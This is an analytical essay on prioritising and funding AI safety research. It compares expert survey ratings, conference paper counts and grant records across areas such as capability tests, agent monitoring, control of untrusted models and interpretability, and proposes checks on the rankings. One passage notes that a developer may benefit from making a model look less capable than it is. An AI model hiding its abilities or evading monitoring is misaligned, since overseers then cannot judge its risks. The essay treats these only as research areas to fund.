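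The largest gap in grant records is research that no safety funder pays for. The forum post compares about 2,300 safety papers with a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and reports a verified link for about 600. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had such a link, and in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The method misses perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the overall result. Most of the growth in papers has come from people outside the organisations that safety funders know best, such as academics with ordinary university funding. A funder who looks only at other foundations' grants will therefore overestimate how neglected an area is.

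Funding for a research area can come before or after its papers. Redwood had substantial funding before it developed AI control, and conference papers on control are still rare. Interpretability was already the largest area at the three conferences by 2023, two years before Open Philanthropy's call and before the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors for interpretability. Few papers in a funded area may mean that the area is new or that the money was wasted. Researchers in an area with papers but few grants may need more support, or they may be able to manage without it.

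### Counting people and computing power

Researchers' time is closer to what a funder wants to know than the number of papers or grants, but it is hard to divide by area. Suppose 20 people work only on interpretability, 10 work only on monitoring, and 30 split their time equally between the two. By headcount, interpretability has 50 people and monitoring has 40. In full-time equivalents, interpretability has 35 and monitoring has 25. Both measures are correct, but the headcounts add up to 90 even though there are only 60 researchers, because the 30 who work in both areas are counted twice.

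For company research, computing power may matter as much as staff. Outsiders can't see how much of it goes to safety, and insiders may struggle to say. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development and customers. Gan also points out that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities, which makes it hard to distinguish from capabilities research. Gan's model starts with 5 per cent of computing power going to safety, but this figure is an assumption, not a measurement.

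Public pledges don't reliably show how many resources a research area receives. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

### Six areas side by side

The next table compares the survey's ratings with what is known about current effort. The paper counts come from the forum post and from Silva and Oduro, in that order. The promise scores for tests and interacting agents are the combined scores calculated earlier.

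| Research area | Promise score | Conference papers | Funding | Neglected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for specific dangers | 19.8 | 55 and 11 | Companies, governments and foundations all pay for it | Not overall, but independent tests may be |
| Monitoring AI agents | 19.7 | 53 and 18 | No total; company spending is private | Unclear |
| Interacting AI agents | 17.5 | 45 and 19 | No total; few signs of company funding up to early 2025 | Probably |
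| Control of untrusted models | 17.0 | 9 and 2 | Part of Redwood's $25 million, and other foundations' grants | Less than the papers suggest |
| Interpretability | 17.5 for validating methods, 10.9 for features and circuits | 657 and 761 | Companies, foundations and investors | No, though validation may be |
| Confidential computing | 15.7 | No category | Large technology companies; amounts private | Unclear |

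Tests for specific dangers are the best example of a highly rated area that already has a lot of support. They were the subject of 11 per cent of company papers but no more than 2 per cent of conference papers, so a count of conference papers misses much of the work. Open Philanthropy's $25 million in grants for testing agents also covers some of the same abilities. For biological weapons, secrecy makes the counts almost useless. One project found three papers on biological risks and the other found one, but testers have good reason not to publish their questions or the answers they get.

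Independent testing may still be "undercapitalized", but none of the counts separates independent tests from the rest. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to design tests their own models will pass, and that outside testers paid by the companies may be too lenient for the same reason. They therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support testing however much companies spend on it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about hidden abilities, since a developer may benefit from making a model look less capable than it is. The OpenAI Foundation is a borderline case because it includes cybersecurity and biosecurity among its priorities but also owns a large stake in OpenAI.

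The case for research on interacting agents is stronger. Specialists rated all six areas highly, and the subject had few papers in all three counts. But the evidence on company work is more than a year old, and at least one foundation, Macroscopic, has cooperation between advanced AI systems among its priorities. As a funder, I would look here first, but I would check what has changed before making a large grant.

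There is too little data to tell whether monitoring is neglected. Companies that sell agents have to monitor what those agents do, and their spending on this could exceed spending on all the public research. Much the same is true of confidential computing.

The paper counts group the validation of interpretability methods with the lower-rated analysis of features and circuits, so validation could be neglected even though interpretability is the most crowded area in the field. Someone could check by re-sorting the 657 papers, because the forum post's data are public.

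### Why experts may disagree with the counts

A specialist may know that an area has hundreds of papers and still call it neglected. There are several reasonable explanations for this, and how a funder should respond depends on which one is correct.

The specialist may be judging the quality of the research rather than the number of papers. Silva and Oduro found 422 papers on red-teaming, but across all their safety papers, 94 per cent relied on automated measurements, under 1 per cent used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4 per cent audited such a system. Someone who wants to know how attacks work on real products could fairly say that almost nobody studies this. The forum post does not score each paper's relevance to extreme risks, because language models were poor at it and human judges sometimes contradicted each other. Expert opinion is therefore more useful than a count here, provided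 that the experts say which kind of work is missing.

Others judge neglect by comparing the effort spent on a problem with the danger it poses, which seems to be what O'Brien and colleagues mean by "undercapitalized relative to its importance". Fifty-five papers may be plenty for a minor problem but far too few for one that could kill millions. The argument is sound, but a funder who has already scored an area's importance would count it twice by raising the area's neglectedness score for the same reason.

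Experts may also know only the work done in their own circle. In 2026 about five in six safety papers at the three conferences had no verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, so someone who mostly talks to people in those organisations could easily miss them. A company employee may see a large internal team that outsiders have never heard of. Most researchers can think of a good project in their own field that failed to get a grant, which makes the whole field look underfunded. In these cases the counts, though flawed, are a useful correction to experts' impressions.

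Finally, a research area can lack something other than money. O'Brien and colleagues list possible causes of a research gap, including a lack of trained people, a lack of access to advanced models, and funders who don't know about the gap. They also cite the five respondents who blamed a lack of funding for top talent, but five optional comments are weak evidence about an entire field. If researchers can't get access to a model, another grant won't help unless the funder can also persuade the company to provide it.

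### Better questions and better records

Grantmakers already ask experts about neglect. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a training placement at the funder, the work includes assessing the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects and interviewing outside experts. A survey could do the same on a larger scale with two questions for each area:

- Roughly how many people work on this full time, inside and outside the large AI companies?
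- If a capable team had a good proposal in this area today, how likely is it that the team would find funding within six months?

Organisers could compare the answers to the first question with the public counts. If experts guess that 20 people work in an area whose papers have 300 authors, they either don't know the area well or have a low opinion of the work, and a follow-up question would show which. The second question is closer to what a funder needs to know, because good teams can still fail to get funding in a large area, and a small area may have more money than it can use. Organisers should put both questions to recent applicants as well as established researchers, because established researchers may have forgotten how hard it is to get a first grant.

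Funders could improve the records with little effort by publishing a rough breakdown of each grant by research area, including general support. Grantees could update the percentages in their annual reports, which would reveal changes of direction like Redwood's. Companies are unlikely to publish their staffing for each area, but they might share the figures in confidence with a neutral body that released only the combined total. Nobody outside the companies can say whether current spending on monitoring is closer to $10 million or $500 million, so even a total accurate to within a factor of two would be a great improvement.

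## Using a ranking to fund research and testing it afterwards

Even a funder who knew exactly how much was being spent on each area could not derive a budget from a ranking. Dividing $30 million among the 76 ranked areas of the 2025 survey in proportion to their scores would give the top area about $610,000 and the bottom one about $135,000. O'Brien and colleagues asked about spending $10 million on each area, so the ratings are weak evidence of what such small sums would achieve. Giving everything to the top-ranked area would also be a mistake, because its best projects would soon have all the money they could use.

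### Dividing $30 million

The figures in the next table are invented. They show how many units of harm each successive $5 million would prevent in three areas.

| Extra money | Monitoring agents | Interacting agents | Hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $5 million | **14** | **8** | **7** |
| Second | **9** | **5** | 4 |
| Third | **6** | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fifth | 3 | 1 | 1 |
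| Sixth | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best plan gives each $5 million to the area where it would prevent the most additional harm. The six largest entries, in bold, show that monitoring gets $15 million, interacting agents $10 million and hacking tests $5 million. This plan prevents 49 units of harm. Spending all $30 million on monitoring, the top-ranked area, would prevent only 38. An equal split would prevent 47, almost as much as the best plan.

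Spreading the money is even more attractive if the funder doesn't trust the ranking. Suppose the three columns are correct but nobody knows which belongs to which area. Putting all the money into one area would prevent about 25 units on average, while an equal split would still prevent 47. This advantage depends on falling returns. If every $5 million achieved as much as the first, both strategies would prevent 58 units on average, and spreading the money would only make the result more predictable.

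A funder can also wait before committing the whole sum. The best plan gives each of the three areas at least $5 million, so the funder could start with those grants and lose nothing, then decide on the other $15 million after seeing some results. This wouldn't work for research that needs a large sum to get started, such as secure hardware.

The table also assumes that the areas don't affect each other, but some make others more productive. Respondents to the 2025 survey suggested using model organisms, which ranked 22nd, to find hidden abilities in models, which ranked sixth. A funder who supported only the top ten areas would pay for the search for hidden abilities but not for the model organisms that could help with it. Other areas overlap, such as hacking tests and estimates of cyber threats, so funding both may achieve less than their separate scores suggest.

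No funder has a table like this for real research areas, but proposals can provide some of the same information. A funder could invite applications in all the top-tier areas, then compare the weakest proposal it plans to accept in one area with the strongest it plans to reject in another. If the rejected proposal looks better, the funder should move some of the money to that proposal's area.

### Who has used the survey and the Consensus

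There is little public evidence that the survey or the Singapore Consensus has influenced funding decisions. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the US Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to fund the most promising areas. A short search found no funding call or government plan that cites the survey. The survey's clearest use in policy is still in advice to the US government from IAPS, where three of the authors worked.

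National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) announced a two-day meeting in April 2026, at the National Science Foundation's request, to identify research priorities for securing AI systems. The survey had already rated more than a dozen areas of security research, but the foundation may have wanted a list that fitted its own programmes.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hope that the second Singapore Consensus can "inform research funding". Singapore, which hosts the meetings, would be the most likely country to use it. In January 2026 its government announced a plan to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research between 2025 and 2030. *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week Gala* (Teo, 2026) mentions the first Consensus but does not present the plan as a response to it. A statement from Teo's ministry, *Singapore invests over S$1 billion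 in National AI Research and Development Plan* (MDDI, 2026), lists responsible AI as one of the plan's priorities for basic research, along with resource-efficient AI, new AI methods and general-purpose AI.

AI Singapore announced an earlier call, *AI Research-Governance* (2025), 11 days before the first Consensus meeting. The call offered up to S$1.2 million per project, and its themes included alignment, safety and evaluation. Its overlap with the Consensus therefore reflects a shared interest, though it could easily be mistaken for the Consensus's influence.

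In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. The call is the closest match to the survey's results, because it funds research on interacting agents, which the survey's respondents had rated highly. It offered up to $10 million, the same sum as in the survey's tractability statement.

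However, the funders seem to have chosen the subject for other reasons. Technion, an Israeli university, says in its notice *Schmidt Sciences* (2026) that three recent papers inspired the call, and it names Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" first. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* justifies the call with earlier research on cooperation between AI systems and the risks of groups of agents.

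Citations are an imperfect measure of a ranking's influence, because grantmakers may use a ranking without mentioning it or cite it for a decision they have already made. Organisers could learn more by asking several funders about their plans before publishing a ranking, then asking a year later what they changed and why.

### Checking the survey's predictions

The survey's tractability ratings are predictions that apply only if the extra $10 million arrives. Respondents answered between December 2024 and March 2025, so the two years they were asked about end between December 2026 and March 2027.

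A high rating looks wrong if an area received the extra money but made no measurable progress. If the funded area did make progress, the rating gains some support, although the progress might have happened anyway. If the money never arrived, the rating remains untested, even if the area progressed. For most areas, nobody knows whether an extra $10 million arrived, so events up to late 2026 allow only a rough check.

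Tests for biological and cyber capabilities had mean tractability ratings of 4.33 and 4.25. Since then, AI companies have run uplift studies on planning biological attacks, and other researchers have found that leading models are better than PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. But a model's higher score is evidence of a better model rather than a better test. A better sign of progress in testing would be tests that accurately predict what people can do with a model's help.

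By that standard, progress has been partial at best. Bengio and colleagues write that current tests still cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Several developers have reported that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. The tests are therefore useful as a warning, but a good result does not show that a model is safe.

Less progress is visible in predicting new capabilities, the survey's top-ranked area, which had a tractability of 4.25. One popular benchmark measures how long the software tasks that a model can complete would take a human professional. Forecasters can extend the trend, but they can't tell from it which new ability will appear next. Bengio and colleagues report that people often discover unexpected abilities only after a model's release. They also describe the recent rise in the number of software vulnerabilities found with AI as abrupt.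 The developers may have expected this rise, so a fair test would need forecasts recorded before the models were trained.

Formal verification received a mean tractability rating of 3.09, which is so close to neutral that almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Bengio and colleagues still consider current methods impractical for the most advanced AI systems.

The survey area covered proofs about AI models and algorithms, which are harder to obtain than proofs about ordinary software. Developers can state precisely that a program must never read outside its memory, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmless answer from a chatbot. Progress in verifying ordinary software therefore doesn't show that AI models are becoming easier to verify. It could still help with AI safety, because the software that confines an AI agent is ordinary code. Bengio and colleagues include proofs about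 such containment in this field, so a rater thinking of containment could reasonably count better software proofs as progress.

Evaluations of automated AI research and development received too few ratings to be ranked, so there is no prediction to check. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the subject urgent because AI companies were using their own models throughout the organisation to develop and oversee new ones. They wrote that even basic measures were missing, such as how research work is split between people and AI, and whether automated safety research keeps up with automated capabilities research. The survey's area was narrower, covering tests of what a model can do, such as proposing better algorithms. A company could have excellent tests of this kind and still not know how much of its research AI was doing.

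A hindsight test should cover the unranked areas and those that respondents said were missing, as well as the ranked ones. Testing only the ranked areas would not show whether the ranking had left out an urgent subject, which can be a worse mistake for a funder than putting two familiar subjects in the wrong order.

### A better test

Four chosen areas can't show whether the ratings were accurate overall. A better test would cover all 76 ranked areas, with judges who assess each area's progress without seeing its rating. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area. They could publish a summary of the answers before the judging starts, so that judges have less freedom to pick a measure that suits the result they expect.

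The areas' mean tractability ratings have a variance of 0.24, of which only about 0.05 is likely to reflect real differences. Even if progress followed true tractability exactly, its correlation with the published means would therefore be only about √(0.05 ÷ 0.24) = 0.46.

With 76 areas, a correlation above roughly 0.23 would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the test could still detect a real effect. The threshold should be somewhat higher because areas in the same category share raters. A positive result would show that specialists can recognise areas where progress is coming, but not that extra money causes that progress.

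The 2026 call on interacting agents comes closer to testing the statement as O'Brien and colleagues wrote it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, so the full sum would pay for at least ten projects. Applications closed in August 2026, which leaves time to write down what would count as significant progress by the end of 2028. This would be a harder test than the survey's, because the money is spread over several of the areas in the survey.

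Funders could also measure how much their money contributes to progress. If they have more good proposals than they can afford, they could draw lots among those of equal merit and later compare the progress of the funded projects with that of the unfunded ones. Some of the projects they turn down will find money elsewhere, which would make the effect of funding look smaller than it is.

### How long a ranking stays valid

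The survey's tractability ratings cover two years ending by March 2027, so a funder planning grants for later that year would be relying on judgements about a period that had already ended. The importance ratings are not tied to a set period, but they may also be out of date if a new danger has appeared or developers have found a good defence.

Better AI can also change how tractable a research area is. For example, language models that write machine-checkable proofs could make formal verification easier than respondents expected in early 2025. Estimates of neglectedness can become outdated even faster, since one funding call can add $10 million to a small field.

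O'Brien and colleagues therefore want to explore a continuously updated "live" survey. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a similar aim and calls itself "a living document", although its second edition came out 14 months after the first.

A live survey would need many more raters. The 2025 survey collected 546 assessments in about ten weeks. If the same number arrived evenly over a year, the 105 areas would average 1.3 ratings each per quarter. Organisers could include older answers in the average, but the score would then mix opinions from before and after important events.

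Real changes of opinion would also be hard to tell from differences between raters. Suppose four people rate an area each year and their ratings have a variance of 1. If they are different people each time, the area's mean has to change by about 1.4 points to be distinguishable from chance. If the same four people return and their ratings have a year-to-year correlation of 0.7, a change of about 0.8 points is enough. With 16 returning raters, the threshold falls to about 0.4 points.

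Surveying the same people about the same list of research areas is the best way to follow opinion over time. The survey can stay anonymous if respondents use a private code that links their answers from different years. But a fixed list soon omits new research, and the meaning of some descriptions changes. In 2024, for example, "monitoring agents" covered much simpler systems than it does now.

Organisers could combine the two approaches by asking about a fixed core of perhaps 30 areas in identical words each year and adding a separate section for new areas. If they had to reword a core area, then for one year they could show half the respondents the old description and half the new one, to see how much the wording alone changes the ratings.

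Between the annual rounds, the organisers could reopen a single category after an event they had specified in advance, such as attackers defeating a widely used safeguard. Specifying the events first would keep them from reopening a category just because they disliked its result. Respondents should not see the current scores until they have answered, since some would shift their answers towards the average.

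Each published score should include the dates of the ratings behind it. A funder who has only an old ranking can still use it as a list of candidates, then ask several specialists in each promising area what has changed since. Asking them takes days rather than months, and it matters most in areas where AI now does much of the research.
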